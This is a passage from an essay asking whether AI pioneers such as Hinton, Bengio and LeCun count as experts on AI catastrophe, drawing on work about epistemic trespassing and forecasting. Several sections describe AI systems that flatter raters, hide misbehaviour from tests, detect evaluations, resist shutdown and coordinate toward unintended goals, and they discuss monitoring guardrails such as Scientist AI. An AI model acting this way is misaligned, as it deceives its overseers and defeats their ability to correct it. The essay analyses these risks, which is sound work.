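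The closest parallel to the pioneers comes from a 1991 study in which Samuel Wineburg gave high school students and professional historians fragmentary, conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the start of the American Revolution. Historians of America did best. Historians of other places and periods did less well, but much better than the students, because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. If AI catastrophe is like this, we should expect the pioneers to judge it better than the average person and worse than specialists, if there are any. How much better depends on how much the questions about catastrophe differ from the ones the pioneers have worked on, and some seem very different.

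Ballantyne has two reasons for doubting transfer in any particular case. Trespassers usually lack a record of good judgments in the new field, and they lack the background knowledge that general habits of thought depend on. Advice to consider both sides doesn't help someone who doesn't know the other side's best evidence. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who claims he can play bebop but has never studied it. We would want to hear him play before believing him. The pioneers have a superb record on neural networks, but that is not a record of good judgments about AI catastrophe.

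LeCun's "zero concerns" and Hinton's remark that assuming a 1% risk would be very foolish are both confident claims, but we can learn almost nothing from that confidence. Ballantyne cites the finding by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise it, because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot their mistakes.

### Which domain did the pioneers advance?

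Building AI doesn't necessarily make these men experts on AI catastrophe, though that premise can sound like common sense because both involve AI. Linus Pauling was a great chemist, and vitamin C is a molecule, but he couldn't work out from chemistry whether it cured colds. The answer depended on what happens in sick people, and finding out took trials.

A defender of the premise has to say which domain the pioneers are experts in, and neither of the obvious answers works. If the domain is training neural networks, they are clearly experts, but most of what determines whether AI kills everyone lies outside it. If the domain is everything to do with AI, including its effects on the world, then it includes catastrophe, but the pioneers have advanced only one part of it, which doesn't make them experts on the rest. Similarly, someone who improves car engines advances the study of cars, broadly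 speaking, but may know nothing about why teenagers crash them.

Much of the subject lies outside machine learning. Part of it is strategic behaviour. A system that expects people to shut it down for misbehaving has a reason to behave well until they can no longer do so, and game theorists and economists have spent decades studying how agents act when others are watching. Another part is computer security. LeCun's claim that bad sandboxes explain the Hugging Face break-in is a claim about security. He may well be right, but his Turing Award was for work on neural networks, not security.

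Whether a company pauses a dangerous project depends on its rivals, investors and regulators, and people who study arms races or industrial accidents know more about this than machine learning researchers do. Combining all of these considerations into a probability of catastrophe takes skill at forecasting, particularly for an event with no precedents. Deciding what to do about that probability is partly a question of ethics. Hinton says that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, but someone with a fatal illness might if the car were going to the only hospital. It also matters whether the passengers agreed to the trip.

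*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* has a parallel from the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically be unable to assess whether lockdowns do more good than harm. The second question involves viruses too, but also lost schooling, bankruptcies and loneliness.

An obvious way to escape the dilemma is to pick a domain of middling size, such as how AI systems behave. That would cover whether training teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour, the danger on which Bengio was most convincing. It is a sensible suggestion, and it makes the pioneers experts on something that matters. It still doesn't make them experts on the final verdict, as a little arithmetic shows. Break the chance of AI catastrophe by loss of control into three parts:

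P(catastrophe) = P(people build an AI able to take control) × P(it tries, if they build it) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

Suppose a builder somehow knows that the first part is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, which multiply to 0.27. The third part depends on security, governments and luck, and she can say only that it lies between 0.02 and 0.8. Her estimate of the whole then runs from about 0.5% to about 22%, which includes both the 1% that Hinton calls foolish and the 10% that he calls reasonable. These numbers are invented, but anyone who knew two of the three parts exactly would have a similar problem.

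A builder who thinks the risk is low could still defend that estimate without expertise on every part of the formula. If any one part is close to zero, so is the product. A builder who could show that nobody will ever make an AI able to take control wouldn't need to know anything about governments. This is Ballantyne's defence from conclusive evidence, and here it could work. A builder who thinks the risk is high can't use this defence, because a high estimate requires every part to be fairly high.

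But LeCun doesn't claim that such machines are impossible. He hopes that hard-wired objectives would make the second part of the formula small, which is an informed hunch, since nobody has designed such a machine yet.

### Nuclear waste and climate models

A few researchers have checked whether scientists' disciplines affect how they judge the dangers of other technologies. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared how 1,011 scientists and engineers saw environmental risks, especially from nuclear waste, and what policies they preferred. Life scientists tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste, and from environmental hazards overall, than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

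The scientists in the fields closest to reactor design were therefore calmer, which seems to fit LeCun's claim that knowledge reassures people. But life scientists know more about what radiation does to bodies and ecosystems, which was outside the physicists' expertise. It's also possible that knowledge had little to do with it and that people who worry about the environment are more likely to become biologists. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a paper on disputes about risk, argues that worldviews and values influence how scientists, like the public, judge risk, especially when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. That describes the pioneers' judgments of extinction risk fairly well.

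The differences that Barke and Jenkins-Smith reported were statistically significant at the 5% level, which means that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. It doesn't mean that the gaps were big. Imagine two groups of 500 scientists rating a risk from 0 to 10, with a typical spread (a standard deviation) of 2.5 points within each group. The smallest significant difference between their averages would be about

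1.96 × 2.5 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.3 points,

which nobody would call a clash of worldviews. So the survey is decent evidence that a scientist's field predicts their view of a danger, and weak evidence about how strongly. It also can't tell us which field was right. For AI, its main lesson is that agreement among machine learning researchers, if they did agree, might partly reflect what kind of people they are and which part of the problem they see. It can't explain why the pioneers disagree, because all three come from the same field.

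Lahsen's finding that climate modellers can overlook their own models' faults bears more directly on builders. She interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them and observed them at work. That method is good for learning how people think, but it can't measure what share of modellers overrate their models. She doubts that builders know best partly because it's hard to say who built a climate model. Several groups contribute to it, so the people who produce one part are only users of the others.

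The same goes for AI, where the pioneers invented some of the parts of the agents of 2026, but other people combined those parts with many later ideas to make the agents. In predicting what a particular system will do, the pioneers may be closer to Lahsen's users than to her producers, and the people who test the system might well know more than either group.

### Who owns the question

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing because it implies that someone owns the subject. He argues that communities of experts mostly certify themselves by citing and promoting each other and denying outsiders the right to judge them. This often works well, but sometimes a group claims authority over a subject without having earned it, which he calls epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists,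 who for years promised that their theory was testable, and a school of American macroeconomists who won Nobel prizes for models that bore little resemblance to reality. In both cases, he says, the criticism had little effect until scholars from neighbouring fields took it to the public.

Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the good that trespassers do. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci was right about masks early in the pandemic when the health authorities were wrong. Nate Silver came to election forecasting from baseball statistics and forced the forecasters already there to improve. In one experiment he cites, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people in each group to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups' problems than for its own.

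Smith is right that outsiders can see things that insiders miss, which is a good reason for the pioneers to speak and for people to listen, but not for people to defer to them. Novelty is useful when people can test an idea and throw it away if it fails. *Epistemic neighbors* (Watson 2022) reports that on InnoCentive, a company that posts unsolved scientific problems online for anyone to attempt, outsiders solved a little over a third of the first 21 problems. That is impressive, and the company could check every answer. Nobody can check Hinton's 10% estimate that way. Silver stopped being a trespasser by publishing forecasts that turned out well, and the pioneers have no similar record on catastrophe.

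Both sides can be accused of squatting on the subject. Builders could say that AI safety researchers are a club that certifies its own members. But LeCun also tries to reserve the subject for builders when he remarks that the terrified are rarely the people who build AI models. If it is wrong to reserve the subject for one group, Yudkowsky has as much right to discuss it as LeCun does.

A related reply is that AI catastrophe has no settled field for an outsider to intrude on. Pauling ignored an established medical discipline with trials and textbooks, but Hinton has no equivalent to ignore. This reply has some merit, since it would be unfair to call Hinton a crank for disagreeing with a consensus that nobody has reached.

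But the argument doesn't give the pioneers any expertise. A field in Ballantyne's sense is only a set of questions, and answering them takes evidence and skills whether or not a university has a department for them. Several of those skills belong to established fields, such as computer security. Even if nobody were an expert on these questions, working in the closest field wouldn't make the pioneers experts. At most, the argument shows that they are as poorly equipped as everyone else, rather than worse equipped than the experts.

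### What people hear when a pioneer speaks

Ballantyne mainly discusses what trespassers should believe. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, thinks this misses the real wrong, which is social. Ordinary people have to trust experts because they can't check what experts tell them. An expert who pronounces on someone else's subject abuses that trust, whether or not he realises it. Ballantyne's argument is mostly about people who recognise that they have trespassed, so it applies less to Pauling, who seems never to have thought he had.

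On this view, Hinton can hold any belief about extinction and argue about it with friends. The problem comes when he states his belief on Newsnight, where viewers may mistake a guess for a finding. Journalists make this worse by calling him and LeCun "godfathers of AI" in headlines, so readers learn of their authority before they see their arguments. Huang's complaint about Hinton's 10% figure is close to DiPaolo's point.

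Hinton has partly answered this objection by calling such numbers wild guesses, but that might not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness who strays outside his subject can't fix the problem merely by saying that he isn't speaking as an expert. Jurors have just watched the court treat him as one, and they presumably go on seeing him that way. A television interview has looser rules than a trial, but headlines still reported Hinton's 10% figure and mostly left out that he had called it a wild guess.

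LeCun does worse on this test, since he offers reassurance without a comparable disclaimer. People who trust him may drop precautions if he is wrong. A mistaken warning can also do harm by leading people to give up benefits, a loss that Hinton's admirers tend to skip over. But it is usually easier to start building something later than to recover from extinction.

If we apply DiPaolo's account too strictly, a builder who sees something frightening in his own work would have to keep quiet until he had mastered game theory and public administration. That wouldn't do much for the vulnerable public either. The best he can do is probably to say what he has seen, say which part of his worry comes from his own work, and leave the rest to people who know about it. Bengio's warning about models that learn to hide their misbehaviour is close to this, unlike an estimate of the probability of human extinction.

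### Neighbours and guardrails

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson offers the pioneers their most useful reply. Watson argues that fields overlap and some sit inside others, whereas he thinks Ballantyne pictures them as ranches guarded against strangers. In Watson's example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient may reject a cancer specialist's advice to do a bone marrow transplant because she knows the patient can't get enough nutrition to survive one. She has crossed into oncology responsibly, since the two specialists share a framework for caring for patients and she has a fuller view of this one.

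An expert's authority in a neighbouring field depends on how much the two fields overlap on the particular problem. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the definition of brain death, because it appears in policies that lawyers help to write, but she would be trespassing if she recommended a ventilator setting. Watson's test for a good neighbour is whether she knows enough to notice when an expert in the other field is talking nonsense. An interior designer, for example, can tell a client when a builder is lying about what is possible.

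This favors Bengio when he doubts a company that claims to have fixed a misbehaving model, because machine learning overlaps so heavily with this part of AI safety research that he is barely leaving his own field. LeCun is similarly qualified to say that a particular disaster story misdescribes how language models work. But machine learning overlaps very little with the question of whether governments would react in time, and there both men are in the same position as the lawyer with the ventilator.

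Watson also suggests that a layperson could check whether an expert has strayed by consulting a "council of trust", whose members should come from different but neighbouring domains and feel free to disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do disagree, but they would make a poor council because they all come from the same domain. Adding a security specialist and someone who has studied nuclear near-misses would help. Ballantyne similarly recommends that experts who trespass on another field test their views on colleagues from that field. But Watson concedes that councils are little help on new problems. AI catastrophe is an even newer problem than the coronavirus was in early 2020, when even good virologists didn't know how it spread.

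In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. If so, the pioneers might pass Ballantyne's test on much of the subject, particularly Bengio, who has been studying it seriously for several years. But Levy and Varley argue that a justified trespasser also needs what they call guardrails, a feel for whom to take seriously, which disagreements matter and when to be careful about dissenting. People acquire this feel mainly through long experience in a domain, and trespassers almost always lack it.

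Bengio's years of playing down his colleagues' worries fit this uncomfortably well. He had the skills to follow their arguments, but he seems not to have thought of them as people he ought to listen to. LeCun may be making the same mistake about the same people now, or he may be right to ignore a field that has little to teach him. Someone with the know-how that Levy and Varley describe could tell which, but that know-how comes from long experience. Bengio has done the most to get it, but he has been working at it only since about 2023, compared with more than three decades in neural networks.

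## The case that builders are experts on part of the question

Watson's idea that experts have some authority in neighbouring fields suggests a compromise. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun may be experts on some of the factors that determine whether AI causes a catastrophe, and laymen on the rest. To tell which, we first have to break the question into parts.

Ballantyne's idea of a hybrid question, one that calls for evidence or skills from more than one field, is a useful model. His example is the question of what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have part of the evidence, and none can interpret all of it.

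A question can also become hybrid. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers mostly studied free will by analysing the concept and inventing thought experiments. Then neuroscientists claimed to have found unconscious causes of apparently free choices, and the question was no longer only for philosophers. Ballantyne adds that a question can be hybrid even if people from only one field are working on it. So even if only machine learning researchers had ever discussed AI catastrophe, that wouldn't make it a machine learning question.

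### What would have to happen

One way AI could cause a catastrophe is if people lost control of it. This would require that AI systems surpass people in all areas, that they pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that people fail to notice and correct this in time. How companies and states act is a fourth part of the question, since it affects the other three.

Builders probably know most about whether systems will surpass people. They have seen which abilities improve when they add data and computing power. In 2023 Bengio cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, for reasons that came from his work. As he explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, GPT-4 reasoned visibly better than ChatGPT did at first, although its makers had probably kept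 much the same basic design and used more computing power and more or better training.

He also relied on Hinton's argument that copies of a digital network can share what they learn by exchanging numbers directly. Human speech carries only about 39 bits a second, so reading out a network of a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years. A machine that learned only as well as a person would therefore soon know far more than any person. This argument is about hardware and learning, so a builder is the right person to make it. Builders are less clearly the experts on when this will happen, because the timing also depends on how long investors keep paying for bigger data centres and on the supply of chips and electricity.

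Builders' knowledge also bears on whether systems will pursue unintended aims. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), traces such aims to the two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate human writing. The people who wrote that text had goals, so the model picks up patterns that reflect those goals. The second stage, reinforcement learning, uses trial and error to make highly scored behaviour more likely, and part of the score comes from human raters. Nobody writes down everything that raters approve of, and raters can fall for flattery, so training may produce a model that flatters people even though no one intended it to. Bengio says that a system "seeks" approval only in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, so his argument doesn't require it to be conscious.

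He combines this with an older argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a system that is good at finding ways to finish its tasks may resist being shut down even though nobody rewarded it for resisting. This argument did not come from training neural networks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a line of theorists for it, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Finding out whether real systems behave this way requires testing them, which outsiders with access can do without being able to build one.

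Builders know how tests fail, which is important for judging whether people would notice and correct the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. But catching a misbehaving system also depends on how secure its servers are, whether worried staff speak up, and whether anyone has the authority to switch off a product that customers rely on. Security specialists and accident investigators know more about most of these factors, though a builder may have seen some of them from inside one company.

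Builders have no special knowledge of how states act. In his letter to laboratory staff, Bengio compares the AI race to 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control and the plan collapsed within a year. He may be right, but a historian of arms control is better placed to say why the plan failed and whether AI companies are in a similar position.

Bengio more or less conceded this in 2023. He wrote that researchers in his field are used to running experiments, but they have no statistics on machines smarter than people and no reliable mathematical models of politics, so they must reason in a way "closer to how many of our colleagues in the social sciences work". The same year, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he was "not an ethics expert".

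### Two builders who agree about capabilities

The division matters because the final answer can depend mostly on the parts that builders know least about. In an invented example, two builders estimate the chance of losing control by multiplying the probabilities of three steps: that systems surpass people, that they then pursue unintended aims, and that nobody corrects this in time. Both have spent years watching models improve, and both put the first probability at 0.8. Anna gives 0.3 and 0.4 for the next two, and Ben gives 0.05 for each.

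Anna: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096, or 9.6%

Ben: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Anna's estimate of the risk is 48 times Ben's, although they agree about capabilities. She puts the chance of unintended aims six times as high as he does and the chance of failing to correct them eight times as high, and 6 × 8 = 48. If a new model made them both certain that AI would surpass people, their estimates would rise to 12% and 0.25%, and hers would still be 48 times his.

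The behaviour of companies and states doesn't get its own number because the other numbers already depend on it. Anna's 0.4 includes a guess about whether a company would shut down a profitable system, and even the 0.8 assumes that governments won't stop the work. So when the two builders agree on the first number, they are partly agreeing about politics, on which neither has special expertise.

According to GZERO Media, Bengio says he and LeCun agree that the risk is possible but disagree about its timing and whether industry can contain it.

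A calculation like this is also easy to get wrong, because each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Ben may have chosen his second 0.05 because companies test their systems carefully. But if a system has reached that stage with aims nobody intended, careful testing has already failed at least once. Ben should account for that, and if he raises the last number to 0.5, his answer becomes 2%. Anna's is then about five times as high instead of 48 times. Ben's answer changed because he thought harder about what his own assumption implies, not because he learned anything new about neural networks.

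Some unintended aims are harmless, so the second number in the product has to cover only aims that would be catastrophic if nobody corrected them. The calculation also leaves out every other route to catastrophe, including one in which a dictator uses perfectly obedient AI to take power permanently. An answer like 9.6% looks much more precise than the guesses behind it. The calculation is more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for measuring the risk.

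### Learning a field by talking to its members

Builders can come to understand the parts they haven't worked on. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. According to Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, people can acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for long enough, and it can be as good as a practitioner's understanding for making technical judgments.

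Their best evidence is Collins himself, who is not a physicist but spent years among the physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he got into a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Collins said that the team hadn't learned enough about noise from its 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough, and that making the detector 100 times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins then asked whether the big detectors would run in the same configuration as the prototype. They wouldn't, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could add noise of its own, though he thought dealing with it would take hard work and was not a fundamental obstacle.

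After nearly a decade in the field, Collins also passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from those of a gravitational wave physicist. The organisers helped him by banning mathematics and editing out signs of personal style. Collins and Evans conjecture that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise could match a practitioner in any test made up purely of talk. They didn't really believe this, so they tested people who had been blind from a very early age, expecting the idea to fail, but it didn't. They still call it a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

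If they are right, a builder could judge AI safety research without contributing to it, as peer reviewers judge work they couldn't have done. Builders also start much closer to the field than a sociologist does to physics, because they already share most of its vocabulary and mathematics. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) argues that skill from one science transfers to another, as when a particle physicist joins a gravitational wave project, only if the newcomer acquires at least interactional expertise in the new field.

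Getting there takes a lot of work, and reading is a poor substitute for conversation. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science can make people think they understand it when they don't. Bengio may be an example. He read and assessed a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people might lose control of AI. Bengio says that he understood the arguments intellectually but hadn't absorbed what they meant for him emotionally, and he went on treating the danger as remote. He may have lacked courage rather than understanding. Still, regular arguments with safety researchers would have made it harder to ignore the danger.

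Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim interactional expertise check the claim by asking themselves whether they could pass a test like Collins's, and if not, which questions would catch them out. LeCun could try to explain how a model might pass every safety test while still misbehaving, well enough that safety researchers couldn't tell his answer from one of their own. He wouldn't have to agree with them. A sceptic or an alarmed builder who passed would deserve much more attention than one who had never tried.

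Collins's experience also shows the limits of interactional expertise. He could ask Barish a good question but couldn't contribute to the physics. He once tried to work out some principles of gravitational wave data analysis for himself, got into another heated argument with the physicists, and later called the attempt futile.

A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the scheme in Collins and Evans's book makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but works less well when many are competing. This is a serious problem for applying the scheme to AI catastrophe, since a builder who wants to learn the language of the relevant specialty first has to know which specialty that is. Collins and colleagues partly answer the objection with the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the pastures.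 Government scientists treated the problem as a matter of how quickly radioactive material decays and how it moves through soil and plants, which left out the farmers, who knew how sheep graze on those hills.

A better description of the problem would have brought them in. Similarly, an AI company that describes catastrophe as a problem of training methods will consult only people who train models. Collins and colleagues think that practitioners should choose the relevant experts with the help of well-informed social scientists, because politicians, the public and the experts themselves sometimes choose badly.

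### Bengio's old work and his new work

Bengio now does safety research himself, and other researchers assess it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out a design called Scientist AI, which his non-profit LawZero is developing. The system would only make predictions and have no aims of its own, whereas most leading companies build agents and then try to make them behave safely.

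Bengio and colleagues describe how it would work. Software first rewrites the training text to record who claimed what. A web page that calls a drug safe becomes evidence that someone made the claim, and the drug's safety remains an open question. A network then learns to estimate the probability that any given statement is true. Its training takes no account of what happens after people use a prediction, so it never rewards an answer for changing the world in some direction. Finally, a guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if

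log[p / (1 − p)] − log[q / (1 − q)] > α

p is the predicted probability of harm if the system answers, q is the predicted probability if it does not, and α is a threshold that people choose. If p were 5% and q were 1% (both invented figures), the left side would be about 1.65 using natural logarithms, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

The team proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get serious harm past the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the possible networks would do that, and nothing in training makes them more likely. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The team lists what the rewriting stage must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. The proof also doesn't cover mistakes caused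 by too little data or deliberate misuse of the system.

So even Bengio's safety research covers only part of the question. It is mainly about unintended aims, and the guardrail is relevant to whether people could catch them. It doesn't address how companies and states act, which Bengio recognizes. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he wants strong governance alongside the technical work, and that LawZero has brought in people with experience in human rights and democratic values.

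Other specialists take the design seriously. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a comparison of ways to keep AI under control, uses Scientist AI to represent the whole approach of making systems safe by design, because it is "the most holistic framework we are aware of". That is good evidence that Bengio contributes to the field, though not that the design will work. His chairmanship of the International AI Safety Report is evidence of interactional expertise, because the chair has to follow the work of many specialists without doing it, although his fame may have helped him get the job.

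His standing on catastrophe rests on his old work for some parts of the question and on his newer safety research for others. By 2022 he had done all the old work and won the Turing Award, and he thought the danger was remote. He became alarmed in the first months of 2023, before he had done the safety research, because machines had mastered language much sooner than he expected. His alarm therefore started with his old expertise and with capabilities, the part of the question where that expertise is most relevant.

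His current view of whether anyone can build a safe system comes from the new work. Infobae reports that he was in despair about the risks three years earlier, and that his research at LawZero has since convinced him that people can build AI without hidden goals. The research didn't simply confirm his alarm, which counts in his favour. But people tend to think well of their own inventions, as the engineers who built the shuttle's engines did, so other researchers' verdicts on Scientist AI should count for more than his.

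A young researcher who had written the same papers would have as good a claim to expertise on unintended aims as Bengio, even though the UN Security Council would be less likely to invite her to speak. His decades in deep learning help him do safety research, but they don't substitute for it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, and capabilities researchers work on making models smart.

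### Whether the parts can be separated

A builder might object that nobody can answer these questions one at a time. A system's goals depend on how its makers build it. Bengio and colleagues call goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified "implicit agency", and trace it to training by imitation and rewards. The same training that makes a system capable may also give it unintended goals and lead it to hide them from testers. If so, someone who understands training knows something about every part of the question, and an outsider who estimates the chance of bad goals separately will get it wrong.

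Ballantyne gives this objection some support. He suggests that experts can retreat from a hybrid question to a narrower one in their own field only if the larger question breaks into pieces, and he doubts that it always does. For example, a philosopher might give up on whether people are free and ask only whether freedom is compatible with a universe governed by strict laws, but philosophers of science and experimental researchers have relevant evidence on that question too.

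But a designer may not be an expert on everything that depends on the design. How engineers build a dam affects both whether it bursts and whether the town below it floods. An engineer who knows everything about concrete may still not know whether the police would evacuate the town in time.

Knowing how a system works also doesn't tell builders what goals it will have. Implicit agency is, by definition, agency the designers didn't specify, and Bengio and colleagues say it may not show in the system's stated answers. Bengio writes that the agents in the summer's incidents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. The people who trained those agents knew more than anyone about how they worked, but that didn't prevent the incidents.

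The technical questions also depend on the political and economic ones. How a company trains its models depends on its rivals, investors and deadlines, and Bengio blames the misbehaviour on the path that companies have chosen. Predicting the aims of future systems therefore takes some knowledge of how companies compete. If the parts of the question really were inseparable, builders could not claim to be experts even on unintended aims, because they would first need to understand the politics and economics.

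The objection does rule out a committee in which a builder, a security specialist and a political scientist each estimate a probability separately and someone else multiplies the estimates together. That would repeat Ben's mistake on a larger scale. Before the security specialist estimates the chance that a test will catch a misbehaving system, she has to ask the builder which tests the system has already passed and understand the answer.

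## The case that nobody is yet an expert on AI catastrophe

Having the builder and the security specialist work together helps only if both have reliable judgment. A more pessimistic view is that nobody's judgment about AI catastrophe deserves much trust yet, however well they understand neural networks or servers. One argument for this view is based on how people become experts, and another on the fact that the three pioneers contradict each other.

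### How people learn to judge well

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often professionals' intuitions are wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his studying people with very good intuitions, such as fire crew commanders. They expected to disagree when they compared their evidence, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they agreed most of the time.

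Kahneman's doubts went back to his service in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each man and could tell how he would do in combat. The training school's results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt no less sure of the next one.

Klein's examples included nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns, who could often tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers took them through particular cases and found a set of warning signs. Some weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

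Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. There must be reliable signs of what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn them. The nurses met both conditions, since infections follow patterns and the tests soon showed whether a nurse had been right. Someone picking stocks fails the first, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A fire commander facing a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports fails the second, because although the building obeys the laws of physics, he has never seen one like it.

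The first condition doesn't require certainty. Good poker players lose plenty of hands but still get better at poker. So the uncertainty of AI's future isn't enough to show that the condition fails.

People also cannot tell by introspection whether they have met the conditions, because a mistaken intuition feels just like a skilled one. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an opinion by the kind of problem it concerns and by the person's history with such problems.

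Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He found that astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, physicists and chess masters performed well, and that stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may judge ordinary accounts well and signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it.

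The pioneers' work on neural networks is like that of astronomers and test pilots, because they can check their judgments against results. A researcher who thinks a new design will recognise photographs better can train it and count its errors. Judging whether an AI system will turn against people, and whether people will stop it, is more like the work of an intelligence analyst, who has to guess what secretive opponents will do and may never learn whether the guess was right.

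### Why surviving teaches so little

According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, expertise grows from "immediate, accurate feedback", which experience can supply only when the task is predictable. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and Hinton told the Guardian, as 凤凰网 reported, that humanity gets no second chance if AI takes over. He meant this as a warning, but it is also why nobody can get good at predicting extinction through practice.

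People can still learn something from the years in which nothing happens, but not much. Suppose that someone can't decide between Hinton's 10% chance of extinction within a decade and the 1% that he calls very foolish, and gives each figure a 50% chance of being right. Ten years pass and everyone is alive. The chance of that was 90% on Hinton's figure and 99% on the lower one, so Hinton's figure now has a probability of

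0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

A whole decade of evidence has moved the person by two percentage points.

The pioneers can reasonably reply that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the kind of judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. They can add that a person with a good theory can sometimes calculate the chance of an event nobody has ever seen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have addressed at length whether anyone has such a theory of AI catastrophe.

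### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory or a personal record of good forecasts. They think none of these works for AI extinction.

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have looked for cases similar to human extinction from AI among animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

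Theory can help, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Scientists can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but even a perfect estimate would not settle whether people could control that AI.

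Without cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very unlikely events. In their example, F always states the true probability of an event, and G does the same except that he never goes below 1%. G's figures for very unlikely events could be thousands of times too high. But this habit affects only about one in a hundred of his forecasts and barely worsens his score each time, while luck moves both forecasters' scores a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

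That number is so large partly because they assume that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Nobody will ever make that many comparable forecasts either, so the argument still holds. It is strongest against people who claim that the risk is one in a million rather than one in a hundred, because no forecasting record could show which estimate to believe.

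Hinton conceded much of this on Newsnight when he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as NDTV Profit reported. This seems to conflict with his view that an estimate of 1% is very foolish. If nobody can give a sensible estimate, it isn't obvious how he can tell that a particular one is foolish.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He asks readers how likely they are to roll a star if they have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. Up to 4/6 is plausible, because the three hidden faces could also have stars. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones would say 1/3. The three answers differ because the person hasn't seen half the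 die.

A single probability does not show how much is unknown. An expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% might think that the evidence is complete and that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. Or the expert might think that 99.6% of the matter is unknown and that a quarter of the little evidence available points to catastrophe. Lohn points out that these two views would mean very different things to a policymaker.

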